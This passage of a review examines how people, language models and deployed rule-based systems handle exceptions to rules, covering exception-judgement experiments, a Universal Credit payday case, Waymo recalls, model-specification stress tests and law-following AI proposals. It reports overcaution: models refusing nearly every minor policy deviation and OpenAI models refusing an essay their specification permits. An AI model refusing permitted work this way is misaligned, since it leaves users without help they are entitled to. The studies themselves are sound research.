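Awad and colleagues hope the approach will extend to other rules, but report no test of a fitted network on a second rule. They say somebody would have to determine new evaluation variables for each one. For a rule against crossing a solid line, these might include the risk to oncoming drivers and how far ahead the driver can see.

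### A neighbour's mailbox and a camp swimming pool

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, covered more rules, using language models in place of a network. Their test consists of 148 short stories, each of which asks whether somebody may break one of three rules:

- **Cutting in line (66 stories).** Many of these come from the study by Awad and colleagues, and others take place in a classroom where children queue for snacks.
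- **Interfering with someone else's property (54 stories).** A stranger offers a man called Hank between $100 and $1 million to do something to his neighbour's property, or threatens to kill Hank's son if he refuses. The requests range from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house.
- **Cannonballing into the pool (28 stories).** A summer camp has banned this kind of jump, in some stories because the splashes ruin children's art and in others because the noise distracts them.

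The researchers invented the camp rule for the experiment, so participants could not have learned its exceptions beforehand, but they still distinguished between reasons for breaking it. About 70% would let a child jump in to escape a bee, although the noise might distract the art class. Only 32% would let a very small child jump in if she made no loud noise but still splashed the art. The ban was meant to prevent splashing, so being quiet did not make her jump harmless. Many people can evidently apply a rule's purpose to a reason that nobody has listed for them.

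Jin and colleagues tried to reproduce this reasoning with a method they call MoralCoT. A language model first writes answers to a series of questions about the purpose of the rule, whether the act defeats that purpose, and who would gain or lose. It then receives the story again, along with its answers, and generates a judgment on whether breaking the rule is acceptable.

The table compares the models' verdicts with those of most participants. F1 balances missed exceptions against mistaken ones, and gives less credit than accuracy does for always giving the same answer. Delphi++ is a model trained on more than 1.7 million moral judgements, and InstructGPT is the general-purpose model that MoralCoT uses.

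| Method | Accuracy | F1, all rules | F1, queue | F1, property | F1, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 60.8% | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Delphi++ | 62.2% | 58.3 | 36.6 | 70.6 | 40.8 |
| InstructGPT | 64.4% | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 66.1% | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

The same questions did not work equally well for all three rules, and nearly all the improvement came from the queue rule. On the property rule, the guided model did no better than a program that always refused, and on the pool rule it gained less than InstructGPT's own score varied when the researchers reworded the prompt.

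InstructGPT was weakest when Jin and colleagues asked it whether an act fitted the purpose of a rule, the question that mattered most for unlisted reasons. It scored below random guessing. In 79% of its explanations it quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances, and it sometimes applied the cannonball ban even on a day with no art class. Without MoralCoT, almost 99% of its errors were cases where it followed the rule but people would have made an exception.

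### Ten policies and a cent too much

The 2022 scores are out of date, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on recent models. The closest successor is *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025, revised April 2026). It tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 and 303 people in the United States on ten policies, each with six degrees of violation. In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake but not to pay more than $10, and the shop's price varies from $10.01 to $25 across versions.

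When the flour cost $10.01, 92% of people bought it. For a delivery service, 60% approved an address 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, and 91% refused one 15 miles outside. The models refused almost everything, however small the violation. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of policy and degree, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group of models, in 48 of them.

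Prompting a model to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. When GPT-4o assessed the consequences of paying one cent extra, its answer was that the friend might be upset. Prompting a smaller model to reason step by step narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only from 45 to 41 percentage points.

Training on human answers worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 50 people's explanations of their decisions about a single policy, then tested it on the nine others. Its average gap was 43 points before training and 24 points on those nine policies afterwards. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on 303 explanations, the gap fell from 37 to 16. The researchers checked whether the models had merely learned to refuse less often, and concluded that they had not.

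In this test, a system learns about exceptions to one rule and then faces another rule. The SEP-net has not been tested this way. The results suggest that some of the skill of handling exceptions transfers, at least among everyday policies. All 13 models are now old, so their refusal rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

Neither the two experiments with language models nor the queue study tests whether someone can notice an unusual fact or decide whether to believe it, because the story always states the fact and the reader can take it as true. In practice, a driver has to notice that somebody has collapsed on the pavement, and a cashier has to decide whether to believe a customer who claims to be diabetic. Success on these tests would show only that a system can weigh an unusual fact once someone has pointed it out.

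### When to stop and think

Weighing every case from scratch would be too slow for a person or a machine. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent should aim for what the affected people would agree to in an ideal negotiation, and use shortcuts when working that out would take too much effort. Of these shortcuts, applying a known rule takes the least effort, universalization takes more, and simulating a negotiation between the people affected takes more still.

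In one version of their proposal, the agent multiplies together everyone's gain over having no arrangement, subtracts a penalty for the effort of deciding, and chooses the decision method with the best expected result. Suppose that keeping to the queue gives a diabetic customer a gain of 1 and the person at the front a gain of 4, while letting the diabetic customer go first gives them gains of 4 and 3, respectively. The products are 4 and 12. If the penalty is 0 for following the rule and 2 for thinking the case through, thinking scores 10 and following the rule scores 4. For a customer who only wants a sandwich, thinking would lead back to the rule and score 2 less than following it directly.

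The proposal explains how one agent could be quick in ordinary cases and flexible in unusual ones. But the agent has to estimate whether thinking will be worthwhile before doing it. An agent that mistakes the diabetic for an ordinary customer will apply the quick rule and never discover the error. Levine also co-wrote the queue study and the 2022 test, so much of the evidence for this account of human judgement comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

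### Acceptable and lawful

These experiments measured moral judgements, mostly about social rules, and none measured what participants thought the law required. Awad and colleagues describe their study as descriptive ethics, meaning that it records what people think is right, whether or not they are correct.

The two kinds of judgement probably agree in many cases, since judges also consider a rule's purpose and the harm an exception would cause. But a participant who says cutting in is "OK" might mean that the rule does not apply, that it applies but has an exception, or that the person broke it but deserves no blame. The law treats these as different findings. Sartor and Wyner kept the third separate by treating an emergency as something that may mitigate a violation.

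In one of DiSorbo and colleagues' scenarios, a driver is waiting at a red light and someone has fainted on the pavement ahead. Of the people asked, 83% said they would drive through the light to help. This is good evidence of what a competent person would do, but it doesn't show that driving through is legal, or even that the respondents thought it was.

Legal rules also protect people who are not there to object. Everyone in a deli can see the customer with the spoon and protest, but a driver on the cross street relies on the red light and does not know that someone has fainted. Universalization accounts for such people only if the person imagining the exception remembers them. That person can also be confident that an exception is justified and be wrong, so Schauer's reason for denying police officers the power to rewrite rules applies here too.

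DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many people. They also expect professionals to follow policy more closely than the laypeople in their study did. All the participants in their experiment and in Jin and colleagues' lived in the United States, and drivers elsewhere may disagree with them about when a rule may be broken. Training a car on these answers would teach it when American laypeople think a rule may be broken, but an engineer would still have to ask a lawyer whether the car may legally drive through the red light.

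## What deployed rule-based systems did with unforeseen cases

Participants in these experiments knew which fact was unusual because the story identified it. When a system is in use, somebody first has to notice the unusual case. Official records about a British welfare benefit and American driverless cars include who noticed such cases, who made the repair and how long it took.

### Two paydays in one month

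Universal Credit is a British benefit for people on low incomes, whether or not they work. A computer calculates each award monthly, adding up the claimant's earnings over an "assessment period", a month counted from the date of the original claim. Under the Universal Credit Regulations 2013, the calculation must be "based on the actual amounts received in that period".

In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal examined how this rule affects people whose payday falls near the end of an assessment period. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. In 2018, 31 March was a Saturday and 30 March was Good Friday, so March's wages arrived on 29 March, in the same assessment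 period as February's wages, which had arrived on 28 February. The next period, from 31 March to 29 April, contained no wages.

Because of the work allowance, a low award one month and a high one the next did not balance out. Johnson had a child and received help with housing costs, so she could earn £192 a month before her benefit fell. Above that, she lost 63p of benefit for each pound she earned.

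| Deduction from benefit | One wage in each period | Two wages, then none |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 63% × (£472 − £192) = £176.40 | 63% × (£944 − £192) = £473.76 |
| Second period | £176.40 | £0 |
| Total | £352.80 | £473.76 |

The difference is £120.96, or 63% of the allowance she could not use in the month without wages. In 2018, a claimant with these dates missed the allowance in four periods and lost about £484, which is close to Johnson's estimate of £500 a year. Her monthly award varied between about £480 and more than £900. Two of the three other women in the case went to food banks. The third turned down a promotion because receiving two of the larger wages in one period would have ended her award for that month.

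The calculator recorded when each payment arrived but had no variable for which month's work the payment covered. The missing variable makes this a grade-three gap, but nothing in the data looked odd, because two payments in a month are normal for anyone paid fortnightly.

### A correct reading and an irrational result

A lower court had ruled in 2019 that the regulations already allowed an adjustment, because earnings "based on" the amounts received need not equal them. Lady Justice Rose rejected this reading, with some reluctance, and held that the department had read its own rule correctly. Many claimants receive money for work they did in another month, such as a sales commission or a builder's final payment. If the rule allowed adjustments for all of them, officials would have to examine payments individually, but Parliament had intended a computer to do the calculation.

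All three appeal judges nevertheless held that it was irrational not to add an exception, which in law meant that no reasonable minister would have struck the balance that way. The problem was predictable, affected many people and discouraged them from working, although Universal Credit was supposed to encourage work. The government's barrister accepted that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy.

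The government cited the cost of changing an automated system. By September 2018 it had spent £1.3 billion on the software and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said that a calculator with adjustable assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds more. Another said that any change would cost at least about £7.35 million, not counting the cost of delays. Staff could instead correct awards by hand, which would take about an hour and a half per award. The court thought the problem might affect 85,000 claimants, so correcting one award for each of them would take about 127,500 hours.

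Rose did not accept that the only choices were a complete rebuild and correction by hand. The dates of weekends and bank holidays are known decades ahead, so she thought the program could check whether a claimant's payday coincided with the end of an assessment period and move the second of two similar payments into the next one. This might not solve every case, but the department had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer".

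The planning documents show that the designers came close to noticing the problem. At a workshop in January 2012, officials estimated that weekends and bank holidays would shift the dates of 30 million benefit payments a year, but their slides did not mention that wage payments would shift too. They also considered a threshold for investigating sharp changes in a claimant's earnings, but the final system did not include it. Such a threshold could have flagged Johnson's apparent drop from two wages to none.

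The department also assumed in its evidence that employers would report the contractual payday even when they paid early, as the tax authority's guidance told them to. If employers had done this, people whose contracts set the last day of the month as payday would not have had the problem. Rao and Georgeff's warning about implicit assumptions concerned sensors, but it also applies here because payroll reports were the calculator's only source of information about a claimant's wages.

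### The repair

The *Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* came into force on 16 November 2020. If an employer reports two regular monthly payments in one assessment period, the Secretary of State "may" now count one of them in a different period. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum* to the regulations (2020), the problem affected less than 1% of working claimants.

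The first version of the repair did not change the calculator much. Officials told the Social Security Advisory Committee, which scrutinises benefit rules, that staff would make the adjustments by hand and would largely rely on claimants to report double payments. In correspondence included in its *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020), the committee said it feared that a significant number of people would still miss out, and asked the department to publish how many adjustments were due and how many it made. The minister replied that the department did not have the data.

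The amendment also did not cover earlier months. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal set aside four decisions about one claimant's benefit in 2020 and told the department to remake them.

The Universal Credit case shows that a program can follow its specification exactly and still defeat the purpose of the law. Ordinary calendar dates caused the failure, and the program produced no warning. But the software is a calculator that has no preferences and does not choose between actions, so its failure cannot show how the simulated car, or any other agent, would weigh one rule against another.

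Automation was only part of the cause. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system. But a clerk applying the same regulation by hand would have reached the same figures, though they might have questioned why a dinner lady's pay appeared to have doubled. Lord Justice Underhill pointed out that administrative systems without computers may also need rigid rules.

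### A slow car and a stopped school bus

Driverless cars are closer to the agents in the simulations, because they choose what to do. In 2015, for example, a police officer noticed traffic queuing behind a Google test car travelling at 24 mph and stopped it. The car's speed cap stayed the same however many drivers were behind it, and only Google could change the cap. Since the cap was deliberate, the stop is clearer evidence of a drawback of the rule than of an oversight.

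Google's project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, since children may be crossing.

According to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault involved a feature that kept the cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. The feature already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

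This looks like a grade-two conflict between the rule to wait for a bus and the rule to keep out of its way. The rules had not clashed before because the software had not classified the cars as blocking a bus in this situation. Testing the rules with the old prediction method would probably have revealed no problem.

Waymo could in principle have corrected the car's prediction of what the bus would do, since a bus letting children off does not need the road cleared. The remedy in the recall report instead stops the car from treating avoiding obstruction as more important than waiting for the bus. That protects children even when the prediction is wrong.

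Waymo detected the first known case, from 22 September 2025, through its monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

### Violations after the fix

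Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it was updating the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the update, but that cannot explain a video dated 1 December, which the district's police chief described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*.

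An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

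Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and the Waymo car had behaved better than the traffic around it until a person gave it a wrong answer. The incident therefore shows that fixing one cause was not enough to prevent violations, not that the November fix failed.

Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* that federal investigators were looking into a further incident from 25 March. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, says the recall did not fully address the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

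### What cannot be blamed on written rules

Counting all 12 citations as failures of hand-written rules would be a mistake, because driverless cars combine behaviour that engineers wrote with behaviour that software learned from data, and Waymo has not published the proportions. The school-bus recall could involve a wrong written priority, a wrong learned prediction, or both. The recall report describes what the car "determined" and "reasoned" but does not specify which components were learned.

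Two later recalls present the same difficulty. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane it could not safely cross, but slow down instead of stopping. The car could represent this hazard, so the failure was in its response.

In July, Waymo recalled software that could let a car drive at speed into a motorway construction zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which could occur together. The car might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it might fail to recognise the construction zone. That failure of recognition could happen even if the car's designers had written a good rule for construction zones.

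### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's designers had foreseen dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

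However, when a car's software was uncertain, it sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car could go, and the car waited for the reply. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals went dark at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. By about 5 pm, they were sending far more requests than usual and the replies were slow. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

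A small overload can cause long delays. In an invented example, the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 12. The backlog grows by 2 requests a minute, so after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 11 minutes. At 9 requests a minute, there would have been hardly any delay.

The designers had planned for cars to encounter dark traffic signals, but not for so many cars to request confirmation about them at once. Waymo says it introduced these requests during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. A test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because it depended on what the other cars were doing.

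Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a region as having a power cut. The second change gives each car information it previously lacked, so it has less reason to request confirmation that a particular dark signal is what it seems.

Accounts of the disruption differ in emphasis. A Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company's filing mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a member of the city's Board of Supervisors referred to fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars at a city hearing in March. SFCTA, the county transportation authority,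 records that Waymo apologised and that the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency workers.

It is also unclear how far Waymo acted on its own. The filing presents the suspension as the company's response to conditions on the road, but Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets. He also said the company needed to be "more proactive" (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

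Unlike the simulated car, the cars in San Francisco and the one in Austin on 12 January could request help when they were uncertain. But the answers came too slowly in San Francisco, and the car in Austin received a wrong answer.

### Who noticed, and how long repairs took

| Case | Who noticed | Time to repair | Who made the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | Claimants | 31 months from the first court claims to the amendment | The department, after losing in court |
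| School buses | Waymo's monitoring, and a media report that led to a federal investigation | 56 days from the first known case until every car had the new software | Waymo |
| Power cut | Waymo and city officials | About an hour from the overload to the suspension, and within six weeks for the software changes | Waymo |

Waymo repaired its software much faster than the government repaired Universal Credit. One reason is that Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely, without waiting for new legislation. Waymo also had less reason to defend the fault, since nobody argued that its cars should pass school buses. The government spent more than two years in court arguing that its system worked as Parliament had intended.

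Even when the repair was fast, it came only after the system had failed. The 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, each involved a car that drove past a bus while children might have been crossing. Johnson and the other claimants had lost money and run up debts before anyone changed the rule.

### Why incident records give no failure rate

These records show that failures happen, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of opportunities to fail. For example, the school district's count of 19 violations by Waymo's cars in Austin would be a rate of 1.9% if the cars met stopped school buses 1,000 times, or 0.019% if they met them 100,000 times.

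The number of recorded failures also depends on monitoring, and successes are recorded even less often. The bus in the January incident had stop-arm cameras that film passing vehicles. A district without such cameras could have just as many violations and report almost none.

Waymo did publish some successes from the power cut, but they do not yield a rate. Its filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Dividing that by 7,000 crossings gives about 23%. Waymo says that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. If only one stop in 20 was due to a dark signal, the figure would be about 1%.

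Comparing incidents from one year to the next is also hard, because the fleet and its territory keep changing. In August 2026, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle. If the cars drive twice as far, they can have twice as many incidents without driving any worse.

The available figures for Universal Credit are hard to reconcile, though it should be easier to measure because its computer stores every award. The government expected the full scheme to cover about 6.5 million households, around half of them in work. One per cent of those working households would be about 32,500, well below the court's figure of possibly 85,000 claimants. The figures may cover different groups or dates, since the scheme was still expanding.

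## Language models given their rules in words

A designer who gives a language model its rules in ordinary language does not have to list in advance the facts the model may encounter. If someone describes a road with a parked car on the left, wet tar on the right and a police officer waving traffic through a red light, the model can use the whole description, even though nobody defined a variable for tar or officers. This removes much of the grade-three problem, as long as a camera or a person supplies the description. The model still has to work out what its rules require in that scene.

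Developers write such rules for their own products in documents called model specifications. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, people or other AI systems compare the model's outputs with the document, and developers adjust the model so that its outputs fit the document better. The paper adds that some models also retrieve the text and reason about it before they answer.

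### Three hundred thousand dilemmas

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how far such documents settle what a model should do. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". For each pair, they had three language models write a user request that forced a choice between the two values. The models also wrote two versions of each request in which the user already favoured one side. In one request, a user who will address a board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.

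After removing failed attempts, Zhang and colleagues had more than 410,000 scenarios, including about 300,000 that were reasonably distinct. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used the scale to score all 12 answers automatically. They defined disagreement as

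D = max over v of SD(r₁ᵛ, …, r₁₂ᵛ)

where rᵢᵛ is the score of model i on value v, SD is the standard deviation, and v is whichever of the two values divides the models more. Disagreement counted as high from 1.5 upwards. If six models score 4 and six score 1, D is exactly 1.5. If 11 models score 3 and one scores 6, D is only about 0.8, so the measure picks out requests that split the models and ignores a single outlier.

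At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. These counts are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers built every request to force a trade-off.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed public specification at the time. Three language models from different companies each read the whole document and judged every answer, and the majority decided. The flagged answers in the table are those the judges found non-compliant or could not decide on.

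| Scenarios (1,000 sampled from each group) | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column would rise even if the Model Spec were perfect, since more varied answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is better evidence of a fault in the Spec. If the Spec clearly allowed some answer, five varied answers should include it more often than five similar ones. Yet among scenarios that divided the OpenAI models, the share with all five answers flagged rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest.

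Models may both disagree and make mistakes because some requests are difficult, and the percentages alone do not rule this out. Even in the last row, at least one model was not flagged in about 95% of scenarios, so the judges usually found at least one answer acceptable.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. The judges agreed 72% of the time on average, while judges who flagged answers at random at roughly these rates would agree 52% of the time. That is 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which matches the statistic of 0.42 that Zhang and colleagues report.

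### Where the text runs out

Two principles in the Model Spec can conflict when a user asks for information that has legitimate research uses but could also do harm. Answering breaches the safety restrictions, while refusing breaches the principle to "assume best intentions". This is a grade-two conflict because nothing in the document ranks the two principles for this case.

Elsewhere the text gives no guidance. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer because the document did not distinguish refusals that offered alternatives from those that did not.

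Zhang and colleagues trace the differences between models to training. When the text settles which of two answers is better, graders who follow it reward the same one, and the model learns to produce it. But when the text conflicts with itself or is silent, graders can defensibly reward either answer, so the model receives mixed signals and other influences determine which answer it learns. The researchers found that these influences differ by company. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok efficiency.

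Models can agree with each other and still violate their specification, so a test that looks only for disagreement can miss violations. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present perspectives from any point of a spectrum of opinion.

### Fixed rules and judgement in developers' documents

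Developers have to decide how much to settle in the written rules and how much to leave to the model. Anthropic's original 2023 constitution was a list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues point out that its values conflicted and that it gave little guidance on resolving the conflicts, so the model had to use judgement. They say Anthropic's revised 2026 constitution tries to correct this. OpenAI settles more of the order of priority in advance through a "chain of command" that ranks rules, but Kolt and colleagues think difficult questions remain.

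The Model Spec combines several kinds of text. The cases that Zhang and colleagues collected show that each kind settles some questions but leaves others open.

| Kind of text | Example from the Model Spec | Question left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The chain of command | Which principle prevails when the ranking does not separate them |
| Specific rule | Guidance on regulated advice, such as financial advice | Whether a teaching example of a bank's loan formula counts as advice |
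| Worked example | Write a tobacco company's business plan without moral comment | Whether an essay against vaccines is a similar case |
| Broad principle | Take an objective point of view | What counts as objective about charging richer regions more |

Adding rules and examples narrows the open questions, as it does in a statute, but every new phrase needs interpretation. Two of the judges disagreed about the loan formula even with the guidance.

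### A separate judgement of legitimacy

Instead of relying on a general document, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, break the decision to violate a rule into steps. Their agents are simulated townspeople whose behaviour a language model generates. Before deciding whether to break a traffic rule, the model gives the situation five scores from 1 to 100:

- the risk of detection and punishment
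- how far the people nearby are obeying the rule
- how strongly others would think one ought to obey it
- the benefit of breaking it
- the legitimacy of breaking it.

Legitimacy depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is the smallest that would work, and whether a lawful alternative exists. Each agent has a legitimacy threshold, and if the score falls below it, the agent must obey, regardless of the other four scores. Otherwise, the model weighs those four scores. A great benefit therefore cannot justify a violation by itself, although it could for an agent that only subtracts penalties.

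In the first scenario, a fire breaks out in a café and the safest way out leads across a red light. In the second, traffic officers stand along the route and tell people to hold back. In the third, two pedestrians who are 15 minutes late for a meeting watch others cross on red. Yehia and colleagues compared PAVE with a version that lacked the threshold and with an ordinary simulated agent, all using GPT-4o.

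| Measure | PAVE | PAVE without the threshold | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke rules unrelated to escaping the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed the officers | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied the people crossing on red | 4% | 39% | 58% |

In 81% of their decisions during the fire, PAVE agents broke the traffic rules that blocked their escape, compared with 12% for ordinary agents. The PAVE agents went back to obeying the rules soon after they escaped. PAVE's figure ranged from 62% to 78% with three other language models, and all four models are now old.

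The comparison between the first two columns is more informative, because only the threshold differs. The ordinary agent was handicapped by its software, which rates the importance of events on a scale where high scores go to things like a break-up or a college acceptance. It therefore gave the fire an average of 29 out of 100 and often carried on with its day. PAVE's average for the fire was 86.5.

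PAVE's designers had also answered most of the test questions beforehand. The instructions for scoring legitimacy include two worked examples: running a red light because of a nearby fire scores 92, and doing so because of ordinary lateness scores 12. They also state that time pressure is not a necessity. The instructions for carrying out a violation forbid an agent fleeing a fire from taking a parked bicycle, and taking property was one of the unrelated violations available in the simulation. These are therefore grade-one tests, although a language model could in principle score a gas leak or a collapsing wall by the same criteria.

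Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they specified the rules by hand and did not test disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities. They also chose the five factors, the bands for scoring them, and the personalities from which the model derives each threshold. A retired teacher received a threshold of 75 and a fashion designer one of 40. In one recorded run, an AI scientist with a threshold of 65 was 12 tiles from the fire, gave walking the wrong way along a one-way street a legitimacy score of 68, and kept going. With the same score, the teacher would have had to obey the one-way rule. This variation makes the townspeople believable, but a court would not normally make a driver's excuse depend on temperament.

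The officers influence PAVE agents mainly through the score for detection and punishment. The agents broke the rules in 5% of decisions within three tiles of an officer and in 65% beyond 12 tiles. Like the simulated car that kept its lane to avoid honking, they respond to a consequence of disobedience. The instructions for the final decision contain no separate duty to obey an officer. Thirty people rated whether the behaviour made sense in excerpts from the agents' decisions, giving PAVE an average of 5.78 out of 7 and the ordinary agent 3.42. They were not asked whether the behaviour was lawful.

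### Telling an agent to obey the law

A designer could leave out the list of rules and build an agent to follow the law in general. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose this for future agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. The agent would serve its user but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm the user too much.

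Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined translating a small set of rules into code before release. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made that unnecessary, because an agent that can read statutes could find the applicable law, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Such an agent could look up a rule its designers had left out, such as the British law on solid lines, which the simulated car could not respect until somebody changed its table. This ability would help less where the law itself has gaps. Even an agent that read the Dutch traffic legislation perfectly would find no ranking between an officer's order to stop in a junction and the statutory ban on obstructing traffic.

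O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws such agents should follow, but they give priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They would perhaps allow an agent to take some actions that might be illegal. They think the case for such agents is strongest in government, where legal immunities often prevent people from suing officials afterwards. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties on the agent itself without necessarily giving it rights.

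A commenter on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early blog post about law-following AI, argued that an AI that follows human preferences will anyway obey any law that is plainly a good idea in all circumstances. That may hold for the law against murder, but it is less convincing for traffic law, because an AI can't tell from people's preferences which side of the road to use until a rule has settled it.

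Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent that follows the letter of the law may find a strategy that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. To follow the spirit of the law, she argues, an agent has to infer that purpose through moral and social reasoning, which brings back the problem of teaching it human values. Fuller's example of a passenger who falls asleep in a station where sleeping is banned supports her, since nobody can excuse him without knowing why the ban exists. But inferring the purpose of one rule is a smaller task than settling what people value in general, and courts can correct mistakes.

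Strict obedience could also be a fault. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a discussion among more than 40 scholars, who noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Rules that officials seldom apply could suddenly bind everyone, which legislators never intended. The students at West Point who would not drive under their own ticketing programs had the same worry. Other participants feared that duties for AI agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Some thought an agent could not fairly bear duties without a few rights, such as a right to appeal, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues write that this seems correct.

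### Borrowing lawyers' methods

Kolt and colleagues place law-following within a wider field they call legal alignment. O'Keefe is a core contributor to the paper, so it develops his proposal more than it independently endorses it. The paper suggests using legal methods of interpretation and legal institutions, such as an employee's duty to ask for clarification, as well as the content of the law.

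The methods of interpretation are the most relevant to unforeseen cases, because they could apply to a developer's document as well as to a statute. Kolt and colleagues describe research that builds collections of past decisions to guide future ones. Such a collection could help with disagreements like the one between two of Zhang's judges over a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. One saw no falsehood in the course, and the other thought the omission made it inaccurate. A recorded ruling would settle the next such request, as the Dutch Supreme Court's 2002 decision settled who gives way during a special manoeuvre. But there would be no ruling to guide the first request, and somebody would still have to decide which later requests were similar.

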